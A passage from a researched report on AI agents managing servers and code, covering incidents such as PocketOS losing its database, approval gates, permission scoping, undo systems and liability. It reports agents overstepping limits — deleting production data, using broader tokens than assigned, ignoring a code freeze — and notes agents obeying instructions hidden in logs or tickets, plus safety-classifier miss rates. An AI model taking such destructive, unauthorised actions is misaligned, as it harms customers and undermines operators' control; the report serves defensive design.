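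The recoveries owed a lot to luck. Neither Crane nor Grigorev could see the copy that saved his data, and both had expected other backups to survive. A supplier's hidden copy may not cover every kind of deletion. In a thread on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased data with a database command asked for the same rescue as PocketOS. Someone replied that the situation was very different because PocketOS had lost a whole volume, and Railway keeps safeguards for that. Commands inside the database also erased the Supabase site's data but left the database itself in place.

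### Why the cases give no failure rate

An agent that updates a server without trouble doesn't make the news, and nobody publishes a count of such runs, so even a complete list of disasters couldn't show how risky an agent is. Sixty-five deletions in a million runs on live data would be a rate of about one in 15,000, while the same number in a hundred million runs would be about one in 1.5 million. As with InfraBench and SRE-Marathon, there is no matching figure for human administrators.

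The number of disasters is uncertain too. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) collected 7,246 reports from September 2023 to May 2026 for Cyera, a data security company. They had Claude Opus 4.7 filter and group the reports, then reviewed the results by hand. They counted 344 relevant cases, including 188 in which an AI system harmed an organisation without an outside attacker. Sixty-five cases involved deleted data or code. Adversa AI counts only nine public cases of a coding agent destroying data in fourteen months. The two companies evidently use different criteria, and both benefit if customers worry about agents.

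There are other reasons to treat Cyera's figures with caution. Its three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, for a total of 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344. Some of its examples rest on one user's complaint on GitHub. Cyera also says PocketOS lost some data permanently, which contradicts both Crane and Railway, and repeats the claim of a second AWS outage that Amazon calls false. Halamish and Tokarev believe the true number of incidents is higher because companies keep them quiet. They are probably right that companies do this, but it makes public cases a poor sample of all cases.

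They found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December. They connect the rise with the spread of coding agents, which is plausible. If companies run ten times as many agents, deletions can become more common even if each run becomes safer. People may also report more incidents once a few become famous, and Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days.

Most of these incidents have been described by only one of the parties involved. The Supabase story is a retold Reddit post, and the fullest public explanation of the Cost Explorer interruption comes from the company that sells the agent. PocketOS is an exception because the customer and the supplier both published accounts, but the two disagree about the token and the backups. Crane wrote his post during the crisis, and in it he quotes a public reply from Railway's chief executive but later complains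 that the executive hasn't responded publicly. Grigorev's account is more convincing in one respect, since he had little to gain from blaming himself.

An operator can estimate its risk from its own record of safe runs, but it needs a lot of them. If 1,000 similar and independent jobs finish without a destructive mistake, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the 95% confidence level. A hosting company that runs 1,000 jobs a month could have a perfect first month and still go on to lose as many as three customers' databases a month on average.

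## Whether human approval catches wrong actions

A hosting company that can't accept that risk can have a person approve dangerous commands before they run, but this helps only if the person notices the bad ones.

### What the approver sees

At an approval gate, the orchestrator saves the model's tool call, sends a person a request for approval and waits. If the person approves, the orchestrator runs the saved call. If the person refuses, the orchestrator returns the refusal to the model, ideally with a reason, and the model proposes something else. The orchestrator has to run the exact call the person saw, because the model may produce a different command if it writes it again. Approvals can also go out of date. If an agent sends a request at 3 a.m. to restart a program and an engineer approves it at 7, the program may have recovered by then, and the restart would interrupt customers needlessly.

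An approval request can show the command, a summary by the model that wrote the command, or a list of changes that a program worked out. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the difference matters a lot. A user asks an agent to remove old build files, which are easy to regenerate, and compile the software again. The agent proposes `make clean && make`. The program `make` follows instructions in a file called the Makefile, which determines what "clean" deletes.

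| What the approver sees | Harmless Makefile | Harmful Makefile |
|---|---|---|
| Command | `make clean && make` | `make clean && make` |
| Model's summary | Removes old build files and recompiles | Removes old build files and recompiles |
| List of changes | Deletes `build/` | Deletes `src/` and `.git/` |

The last entry means the loss of the source code and its whole history. The summary's wording is invented, but an agent that hasn't read the Makefile would have no reason to write anything different in the harmful case.

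Wu's group produces the list by running the command in an isolated container and recording which files change. Terraform's plan is a similar list for cloud resources. A list from a trial run can be wrong if the command behaves differently the next time, and the trial run itself may have effects outside the container that can't be undone, such as sending an email to a customer.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. Many approval prompts show only the command. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

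A reviewer who sees an exact description of an action can still miss a problem that began several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file named `report.csv` and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so a reviewer who doesn't know where the file came from would probably approve the request.

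The researchers tested four ways of presenting such requests. Each of 80 volunteers saw one of the four and judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's rules.

| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's rules and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
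| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information clearly helped reviewers, but they took about twice as long to use it. The benefit of rearranging the facts is less certain, because the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Reviewers missed violations equally often with both displays when the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps.

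### How closely people watch reliable machines

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) traces the worry about human supervisors back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Bainbridge argued that when a machine takes over routine work, its supervisor loses the practice needed to step in when it fails. Later researchers found that people also tend to monitor a machine less closely when it is reliable.

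Dissanayake's group looked for the same behaviour in 36 programmers who worked with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a defect that the available tests didn't detect. The programmers readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, even when they felt confident. Some ran only general checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. In earlier interviews, one person described checking an AI system's work at first, then stopping once it seemed to be doing a good job.

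The largest test of approval prompts comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research company had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

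People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants who didn't work in software supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve or block each action blocked these seven 59.6% of the time.

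One likely reason for the gap is how often bad requests appeared. They made up half of the requests in Hossain's study and more than a third in Yan's, so people had good reason to keep checking, while Anthropic's testers saw one per session. The studies also differ in their participants and kinds of action, so the comparison can't prove that rarity caused the gap. But harmful commands are also rare in real pipelines, so Anthropic's result is more relevant to a long series of routine prompts.

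The test may still understate how well people catch wrong actions. The testers had little to lose in a test environment, whereas an engineer who could wipe out a customer's shop would probably read more carefully. Anthropic also sells the automatic approver it compared with the testers, so it benefits if people look bad at this job.

### What users do with approval prompts

Claude Code users accept 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because if one request in 200 is harmful, a perfect reviewer accepts 99.5% of requests.

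Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they don't accept everything automatically, though a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does.

Experienced users approve fewer individual actions and interrupt more. Blockchain News reports that in an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions rose from about 5% of turns to 9%. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's account, cautions that part of the change may come from users adjusting the default settings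 to suit themselves.

Interrupting an agent makes sense for a programmer who is watching it edit files that are easy to restore, but it provides much less protection on a live server. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database in nine seconds, and a pipeline that runs overnight may have nobody watching it. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software workers described supervising agents less closely as their confidence grew, and one said that following an agent too closely defeats the purpose of using it.

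### More changes than reviewers can read

Programmers usually review finished changes rather than single commands, which also takes attention. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. By April 2026, the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

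The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, but the number of reviewers rose only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

The company didn't have to undo a larger share of its changes than before, which is some evidence that the thinner review did little immediate harm. Security flaws, however, can go unnoticed for years. The company gave its developers unlimited use of AI tools, so other companies may see a smaller rise in output and less pressure on reviewers.

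Public projects show a less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in AI projects on GitHub, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no signs of AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests that did show signs, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few very active contributors may explain much of it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents, the review rate fell below 30%. It had been only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so agents can't account for the whole difference.

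### Two hundred requests a day

In an example with invented numbers, a pipeline sends a reviewer 200 requests a day, one of which is harmful. The reviewer catches 60% of harmful requests when fresh at the start of the day, and this rate falls steadily to 10% by the end. If the harmful request is equally likely to arrive at any point, the reviewer has a 35% chance of catching it. Over 100 days, 65 harmful actions would go ahead on average.

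Suppose the pipeline asks only about the five irreversible actions each day, and the reviewer stays fresh. If the harmful action is always among the five, 40 harmful actions go ahead in 100 days instead of 65. If it is among them only 80% of the time, the reviewer catches 48, misses 32 and never sees the other 20. Those 20 can be reversed if somebody notices them.

Asking less often is better here if the five requests include more than about 58% of the harmful actions (0.35 divided by 0.60). An operator that chooses the wrong five could easily do worse than one that asks about everything.

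Fewer requests also give the reviewer more time for each. At 33 seconds per request, roughly the median for the best display in Hossain's study, 200 requests take about 1 hour and 50 minutes. A reviewer could spend ten minutes on each of the five and still finish an hour earlier. If the extra time raised the catch rate to 90%, the reviewer would stop 72 of the 100 harmful actions, even though 20 would never reach the gate.

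### A second model as the approver

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how a model can take over most approvals from people, who may get bored after 50 prompts. Actions that only read files and edits inside the project folder go ahead without a check. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a classifier, which first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks the action, a slower second step reconsiders the decision. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, which might be persuasive but wrong.

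When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the program asks a person to take over. If it is running without a person, it stops.

Anthropic tested this system on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated a vague request, such as "clean up the PR", as permission for the action.

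In the experiment with planted commands, the classifier blocked 89% of them, far more than the testers did. The testers stopped only six commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, though, and model approvers do much worse on harder cases. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an 81% miss rate in a test of 128 deliberately ambiguous situations.

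Wu and colleagues tested harm that is hidden from the approver. In 102 tasks, a tool that the user had asked the agent to run also deleted or overwrote an important file. Without an approver, 71.6% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 62.7% with Claude Code's automatic approval. However, the researchers ran Claude Code's approval classifier on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna instead of an Anthropic model.

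Their own approver, which used the same model, was much stricter when it had only the conversation and the command. Harm fell to 17.6%, but the approver also blocked 61.8% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. When the researchers added a list of what the command had changed, the approver could tell a dangerous command from a safe one with the same text, and harm fell to 7.8% and false alarms to 1.0%. The list raised the average cost of model calls from 1.7 to 1.9 cents per task, and a typical approval took 3.2 seconds.

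A model can also screen requests and send the ones it flags to a person. At Anthropic's measured error rates, a classifier that checked the 200 hypothetical requests would flag an average of 0.83 harmful actions and 0.80 harmless ones a day. The reviewer would get fewer than two requests a day, about half of them harmful. That is roughly the proportion in Hossain's study, where people did fairly well. The reviewer would never see the other 17% of harmful actions, and a classifier with the same blind spots as the agent would miss more.

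According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November 2026 interactive Claude Code sessions used automatic approval by default on every plan. Sessions started from another program still began in manual mode, so operators who build pipelines this way have to turn on automatic approval themselves. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production.

### Fewer and clearer requests

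Cutting the number of requests doesn't guarantee that people read the remaining ones carefully. In another part of Yan's experiment, 35 participants set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending messages, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules.

People who set rules saw an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but they and their rules blocked only 39.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. When asked to approve one of those actions, they did so 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% among people who reviewed everything individually. Perhaps having set the rules made them feel protected. Some of the approvals were also reasonable, since few people would object to an assistant calling the airport to confirm a flight.

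An operator can therefore get more from deciding in advance whether an action is allowed than from requiring approval each time. For example, if a job never requires deleting anything, forbidding deletions is better than having the pipeline ask before each one.

An operator can let an agent restart a program immediately and make only deletions wait for an engineer. This addresses another objection to approval gates, that they delay urgent repairs at night, because deletions are seldom urgent. The exception is when a disk is full, and even then the agent may be able to add space instead.

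The loss of skill that Bainbridge described is harder to prevent. An operator could have its engineers do some repairs by hand. It could also plant harmless test requests among the real ones, as in Anthropic's study. The tests would at least measure how many bad requests the reviewers catch. They might also keep reviewers alert by making bad requests less rare, though none of these studies tested that.

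The right approver also depends on what could be wrong. A toy shop's owner knows when the shop closes but probably can't judge a change to a plugin's code. An engineer at the hosting company may understand the code without knowing the shop's hours. If the shop's pipeline has recorded "not before 06:00" by mistake, it will request approval to upgrade the live site mid-morning. An engineer who sees only a command that sets PHP to 8.4 would have little reason to refuse. If the request also shows the current time and the owner's own sentence about closing time, the engineer can spot the mistake in a few seconds.

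## Whether permissions, checks and undo can contain a wrong action

If nobody notices a bad command in time, the customer's safety depends on what the agent's credentials allow, what checks run before a command, how the cloud handles conflicting changes, and whether the operator can restore what the agent changed.

### What a token should permit

The founder of PocketOS had created a token to manage web domains, but an agent used it to delete a storage volume. Suppose the toy shop's hosting company needs a token only to point the shop's domain, toyshop.example, at a new server.

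| Request | Should the token permit it? |
|---|---|
| Read the records for toyshop.example | Yes |
| Change the server address in those records | Yes |
| Remove the domain from the site | No, because the job doesn't need it |
| Change another shop's domain | No |
| Read the database password | No |
| Delete a storage volume | No |
| Create another token | No |

To enforce this table, a hosting company needs tokens that limit both where a program can act and what it can do there. Railway now tells customers to choose the narrowest token the task needs, but its API tokens still limit only where a program can act, so a token used to manage domains in production can apparently also access the production database.

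In the Railway forum thread *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, dimau asked for a read-only token. The accepted answer was that none existed, and it suggested telling the agent to ask before deleting anything. Such an instruction is much weaker than a permission, as the code freeze at SaaStr showed. Railway offers finer limits for apps that connect through its browser login. The app requests one of three access levels (viewer, member or admin), the user chooses which projects to share, and the access token expires after an hour.

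Other hosts divide permissions by type of resource. According to Akamai's *Delete a volume*, a program needs write access to volumes to delete one, so a token limited to domains can't delete volumes. But an agent given write access so it can create volumes can also delete them, and Akamai can't undo the deletion.

A narrow token does little good if the agent can reach a broader one, as the PocketOS agent could. An operator therefore has to keep other tokens off the machine where the agent runs. The orchestrator can also hold the token and add it to approved requests, so the model never sees it.

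Separating customers from one another limits the damage further. In a small pilot, *ANI-Gamut (2026)* had agents configure routers that several customers shared. Agents with a more convenient interface completed more tasks, but the interface did not change how much they harmed other customers, because the network itself kept the customers apart.

Agents also read text that strangers wrote, in log entries, support tickets and web pages. This text reaches the model in the same form as the operator's instructions, so the model can mistake part of it for an order. Better models probably make this mistake less often, but an operator can't know in advance everything an agent will read. Permissions should therefore limit the damage even if the model obeys the text. For example, an agent that reads customers' tickets shouldn't have a token that can delete backups, even if it seems good at spotting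 suspicious requests.

### Checks before a command runs

A program can test some commands without carrying them out. The command-line tool for Kubernetes has a dry-run option that reports errors such as a setting in the wrong format. A dry run can't show that a new version of the shop's software crashes at the checkout, because the new version never starts.

Terraform's plan lists the resources it would create, change or delete. At DataTalks.Club, a plan based on the old state file would have listed the live database for deletion. A program could have compared the planned deletions with the duplicates the agent was supposed to remove, and stopped when the two didn't match. An even simpler check is to cap the number of deletions for each type of job. A PHP upgrade needs no deletions, so the program can reject any upgrade plan that includes one.

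But the plan covers only what one Terraform setup manages. Li and colleagues point out that Terraform can't detect changes that other workflows are making at the same time. A correct plan can therefore go out of date before Terraform applies it.

Operators can also write rules that block particular actions. A blocklist forbids the actions it names and allows all others, so it fails when its author overlooks a harmful one, such as the Prisma command that wiped the Supabase site.

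A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones because the program refuses any action the list's author didn't think of. *Rebooting Microreboot (2026)* describes a repair system in which agents can propose only seven kinds of action. A program checks which services each proposal affects and whether it conflicts with other work. If the program rejects a proposal, the planning agent receives the rule it broke and gets up to three attempts. The system's safety doesn't depend on the agent's good judgement, although the agent can still choose a useless repair from the seven. A person has to handle any fault that needs a different kind of action.

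### Two agents and one virtual machine

An action can pass all these checks and still clash with another. In the earlier example from Li's group, one agent kept retrying a deletion until it destroyed the virtual machine that another agent had just created as a replacement. Which agent succeeds depends on chance. If the deletion happens first, the second agent finds the machine gone and creates a new one, so the customer keeps paying for a machine that somebody wanted to remove.

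CloudWeaver, the group's layer for checking requests, keeps a global view of all the customer's resources, their dependencies, pending changes and who requested each one. Each agent gets a local view of only its own resources and those it shares. CloudWeaver checks a request against the agent's local view, then works out what the request would change in the global view.

CloudWeaver locks the resources involved before it forwards the request. To create a virtual machine, for example, it puts an exclusive lock on the new machine, so nobody else can change it, and a weaker lock on the subnet, the part of the network that contains the machine. Other agents can still create machines in the same subnet, but nobody can delete the subnet until the work is finished.

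CloudWeaver also reserves capacity. Suppose a customer can use ten processors in a region and already uses six. Two agents each request a three-processor machine. Either machine would fit, but both would bring the total to twelve. CloudWeaver reserves three processors for the first request and stops the second before it reaches the provider.

When the system stops a request, it tells the agent which resource caused the conflict and what the other agent is trying to do. The deleting agent could learn that a replacement is under way and stop retrying, but Li's group didn't test this example. Each lock covers a single operation and a replacement takes two, so the system would also have to protect the new machine after the second operation ends.

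In the group's trial of six Azure operations, two sessions each tried to add a subnet to the same network. Azure doesn't allow both changes at once, so it rejected one when the researchers sent every request as soon as it was ready. CloudWeaver made one subnet wait while unrelated work continued, and finished in 22.6% less time than running the operations one by one. The group also used mathematical tools to prove that sessions can't block one another forever. This is good evidence for the locking method, but a trial of six operations doesn't show how CloudWeaver would handle hundreds of agents.

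### Undoing a failed repair

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe a group of agents that repair cloud systems without people. One agent makes changes, and a separate undo program reverses them if they don't help:

1. STRATUS records the state of the system.
2. The repair agent runs a plan of at most 20 commands.
3. STRATUS compares the severity of the problem before and after.
4. If the severity has risen or the system has crashed, STRATUS restores the recorded state, and the agent can try another plan.

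The severity score is *w*₁*A* + *w*₂*V* + *w*₃*L*, where *A* is the number of alerts, *V* is the number of broken service guarantees (such as a maximum response time), and *L* is the number of unhealthy machines. The weights set how much each number matters, and a total outage has infinite severity.

In one of the researchers' examples, the severity score is 15 before an upgrade, rises to 22 while the service is down and ends at 11, so STRATUS keeps the upgrade. With an upgrade to a faulty version, the score rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so STRATUS undoes the upgrade and the score returns to 15. If undo always works perfectly and no other agent changes the system meanwhile, the score after each attempt can't be higher than it was at the start.

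STRATUS saves the state of a resource before changing it, so it can undo its changes in reverse order if it has to. No language model chooses the undo steps. STRATUS refuses actions it can't reverse, or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to backup storage instead of deleting it.

The researchers tested the value of undo on 13 repair problems with GPT-4o.

| Method | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
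|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 of 13 | 73 s | $0.16 |
| Retries without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 s | $0.93 |
| Retries with undo | 9 of 13 | 812 s | $0.88 |

Retries alone hardly helped, because each attempt started with the damage left by the last one. The next best agent with the same model solved 6 of the 13. Current models would probably succeed more often on the first attempt, so undo might improve their results less.

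On a second test, ITBench, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems. In eight of these, the agent cleared the fault by restarting the affected programs, which is the same weakness that SREGym's researchers criticised. A bad setting on a real server would usually survive a restart. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems (2026)*, a review of the field, notes that the evidence for practices such as rollback comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

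The guarantee also covers only the score after each attempt, but customers use the system during the attempt. If the faulty upgrade takes the checkout offline for ten minutes, a perfect rollback won't bring back the shoppers who left. The score misses damage that triggers no alert. If a repair deletes last year's orders and the shop keeps running, the score may not change, in which case STRATUS would keep the repair.

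### What undo can't restore

*POLAR (2026)* cites a strict definition from research on planning, under which an action is reversible if some sequence of later actions restores the original state. Many business actions can't meet this definition, but an operator can partly make up for them with another action, such as refunding a wrong charge, a practice programmers call compensation.

| Class | Example | What the operator can do | What may remain |
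|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Changing a setting on a staging copy | Restore the old value | Usually nothing |
| Reversible at a cost | Charging a customer twice | Refund the second payment | Bank fees and a complaint |
| Reversible at a cost | Damaging a shop's database | Restore last night's backup | Today's orders are missing |
| Irreversible | Emailing customers the wrong discount | Send a correction | Customers have read the offer |
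| Irreversible | Publishing a secret key | Cancel the key | Someone may have copied data |
| Irreversible | Deleting data and every backup | Rebuild from other records | Some data is gone for good |

A refund or other compensating action can itself fail. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution (2026)* stresses that a compensating action is a separate operation with its own permissions. An agent allowed to charge cards but not to refund them can't reverse a mistaken charge.

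Some systems ask a language model to work out the compensating action. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC) (2026)* criticises this because the model can choose the wrong action or fill in the wrong details. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents (2026)* instead says that any rule permitting an action must also state how to compensate for it. This makes sense because the programmer who writes a payment tool has time to test its refund, whereas an agent in the middle of a failure may have only an error message to work from.

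Such preparation still seems unusual in research. *Always-On Agents (2026)*, a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back. Some of the others may have studied agents that don't change anything outside themselves.

### Holding actions back

Delaying an agent's emails leaves time to catch a wrong one, which can't be recalled once sent. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that treats a whole task as one transaction, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. The agent edits a private copy of the files, while emails and other outgoing messages wait in an outbox. At the end, a program checks the whole task and either applies the changes and releases the messages, or discards everything.

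The delay lets the program detect problems that aren't visible in any single command. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and writes a chat message to the engineers. Each step looks reasonable, but Cordon keeps a record of where the summary came from, so it can stop the message if the chat channel isn't an approved place for the secret. In another, an agent runs a cleanup command in a folder it has permission to change. Cordon finds that the command would delete an unusually large number of files and discards the deletions.

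The researchers tested Cordon on 45 workflows that would cause harm if nothing stopped them, and it stopped all 45. Simplified versions of existing defences, such as checks on single commands, stopped 14 and detected another five only after the harm was done. The researchers built both the test and the simplified defences, and designed the workflows around the gaps Cordon fills, so the perfect score is less impressive than it looks. Cordon would probably do worse on problems its designers hadn't considered.

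Cordon can undo only changes that pass through it. If a tool changes a remote database directly, Cordon has to block the tool or record that it can't reverse the change. The outbox also doesn't suit jobs that need a reply partway through. If the toy shop has to confirm its Christmas hours before the agent can continue, the agent can't hold the question until the end. The operator could split the job in two, with a check before the question goes out.

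### What Railway changed after April 2026

A service can also queue deletions instead of running them immediately. Eleven days before PocketOS lost its database, antjanlaban (2026) asked Railway for help in *Postgress volume lost*. The customer had meant to delete one of two volumes through the API but had deleted the one with the production data by mistake. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour delay applied only to deletions made on the website. Railway therefore knew about this difference before it made the PocketOS deletion so damaging.

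Railway has extended the delay to the API and, according to Abdelwahab, now also delays the deletion of backups. In August, Railway (2026) introduced access groups, which hide projects from staff who don't need them. An account token can access whatever its owner can, so tokens created by these staff should have less access too. The groups are available only on certain plans, and administrators can still access every project.

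Railway's own agent prepares destructive changes for a person to review instead of applying them at once. In May, *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026) reported that this agent had replaced a production volume with an empty one. Railway's automated support replied that the screenshots showed both changes as discarded, so neither had taken effect. Judging from this reply, the agent proposed a destructive repair and the review step stopped it.

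The 48-hour delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. Railway emails a restoration link to the workspace's administrators, according to a reply in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*. If an agent deletes a volume on Christmas Eve and nobody reads the email until 27 December, the data may be gone.

The delay can also confuse whoever ordered the deletion. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a customer complained that Railway reported success but the volume remained. It was in the 48-hour queue. An agent might conclude that the deletion had failed and look for a more forceful method, so the tool's reply should state when the deletion will take effect.

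Wiping a volume can be harder to undo than deleting it. When muckenhammer-create asked for help in May (*Production Data Loss*, 2026), the reply described the 48-hour delay for a deleted volume but offered no comparable way to recover a wiped one. Railway's *Backups* warns that wiping a volume also deletes all its backups. An agent that can wipe volumes can therefore still cause a permanent loss in one step.

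Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* recommends three kinds of backup for Postgres, a widely used database program. One is scheduled copies of the storage volume, which restore the database to a fixed time, such as the previous night. Another is point-in-time recovery, which can restore it to any moment in roughly the last four weeks. This helps when an agent runs a destructive command inside the database, but the customer has to turn the feature on in advance. Point-in-time recovery creates a second database beside the damaged one, so staff can copy back missing rows without losing newer data, such as recent orders.

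The third kind is an exported file that the customer can keep anywhere. According to the guide, only exported files kept offsite survive the deletion of the whole project. But the guide's example keeps these files in storage that belongs to the same project. Storage at another company, under an account that the agent's tokens can't reach, would be safer.

A backup also has to work. The guide recommends regularly restoring an exported file into a spare database and recording how long it takes and how old the data is. Railway's two pages conflict on what happens when a customer restores a scheduled copy of a volume. According to one, this removes all newer backups, and according to the other, they remain on the old volume.

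### A permitted mistake

None of these barriers would reliably stop an agent from publishing the wrong price. Suppose the toy shop asks the hosting company to reduce a wooden train set from £49 to £44, and the agent enters £34. Its token permits price changes in this shop and nothing else. The request has a valid format, no other agent is editing the product, and the page loads normally. STRATUS's severity score wouldn't change, because a cheap train set triggers no alerts. The shop can restore the right price in seconds, but it may already have lost £300 by selling 30 train sets for £10 less than it intended.

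A rule that refuses price cuts of more than half would let this one through. A 20% limit would stop it, but would also stop a genuine half-price sale. A program can detect the error only by comparing £34 with the £44 in the shop's request, and this would not work if the shop itself had typed £34 by mistake.

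## Who answers for damage to a customer's system

Suppose the hosting company's agent deletes the toy shop's database and all its backups a week before Christmas. The shop loses £8,000 in profit on missed orders and spends £2,000 rebuilding its records from receipts and emails. The agent can't pay the £10,000, so the loss falls on the shop, the hosting company or one of the hosting company's suppliers.

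### One loss and three contracts

The toy shop has a contract only with the hosting company, so it would complain there first. Under Hostinger's (2026) special terms for its AI Builder, which makes websites and apps, the customer is "fully responsible" for the outputs and for "any actions taken based on those Outputs". These terms don't cover server administration, but if the shop had agreed to similar ones for its server, it would bear the whole loss unless the law overrode them.

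The shop could dispute this reading because the wording better fits an owner who reads and follows a model's suggestion than an agent that deletes a database by itself. An archived version of Anthropic's terms, apparently for consumers, is harder to dispute because it makes the user responsible for "all Actions" as well as all inputs.

Hostinger also tells customers to assess the security of what the AI Builder makes themselves before they use it, although it offers the product to people with no coding expertise. A shop owner who needs the service probably couldn't find a security flaw in a PHP plugin.

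If the hosting company pays the shop, it may try to recover the money from its own suppliers. Its claim against the cloud company that rents it servers looks weak if the deletion request had a valid token, as at PocketOS, and the cloud company carried out the request. The claim would be much stronger if the cloud company had promised to keep deleted data for 48 hours but erased it immediately.

The hosting company would probably recover little from a model vendor either. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the operator has to decide whether outputs suit its purpose, "including where human review is appropriate". Anthropic supplies the outputs "as is". It excludes liability for indirect losses, in which it includes lost profits and lost data, and limits other damages to the fees the operator paid in the previous 12 months. If the hosting company had paid £4,000 in fees over that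 period and the same fault had cost 50 shops £10,000 each, it could recover at most £4,000 of the £500,000 loss from Anthropic.

Anthropic promises to defend operators against third-party claims only if they concern intellectual property, such as copyright. In return, operators promise to defend Anthropic against some claims. The shop never signed Anthropic's terms, so it might try to sue Anthropic directly. If the shop's claim related to data that the hosting company had sent to the model, Anthropic could argue that the hosting company must defend Anthropic and pay any judgment. The 12-month limit doesn't apply to the hosting company's promise, so the company could owe far more than it could recover.

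OpenAI's *Business terms* similarly make the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs". That wording goes back to at least 2023, so an operator should check its current agreement. Cognition's *Enterprise Terms of Service*, which cover a coding agent, repeat Anthropic's clause about evaluating outputs almost word for word. Companies between the vendor and the operator can thus pass the duty to check from one contract to the next until it reaches the shop, which is the least able to carry it out.

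Loyal Agents, which keeps dated copies of AI companies' terms, points out that an agent provider can accept limited duties to its customers even if the model vendor accepts none. The hosting company, for example, could promise to restore lost data within a day and to pay up to £10,000 if it fails.

If one job in 10,000 destroyed a database and each loss cost £10,000, this promise would cost an average of £1 per job. But an operator that has run only 1,000 jobs, all without such a loss, can't rule out a rate of 3 in 1,000, which would cost £30 per job. This uncertainty gives a new operator good reason to avoid the promise and the customer good reason to ask for it. Before making the promise, the operator should ask its insurer in writing whether its policy covers a deletion by an agent with valid credentials.

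### Why several vendors make the cause hard to assign

To recover money from a vendor, the operator would have to show that the vendor's model caused the loss. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, separates the question of what caused a loss from the question of who authorised the action. An operator may know which agent deleted a database but not whose permission it had, for example because several people and programs shared one credential.

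The cause of the damage can be hard to find for any of three reasons. The record may have gaps, it may be complete but too complicated for anyone to pick out the decisive step, or there may be no decisive step because several reasonable actions combined to do the damage. Better logs help with gaps and can make a complicated record easier to read, but they can't identify a decisive step where there wasn't one.

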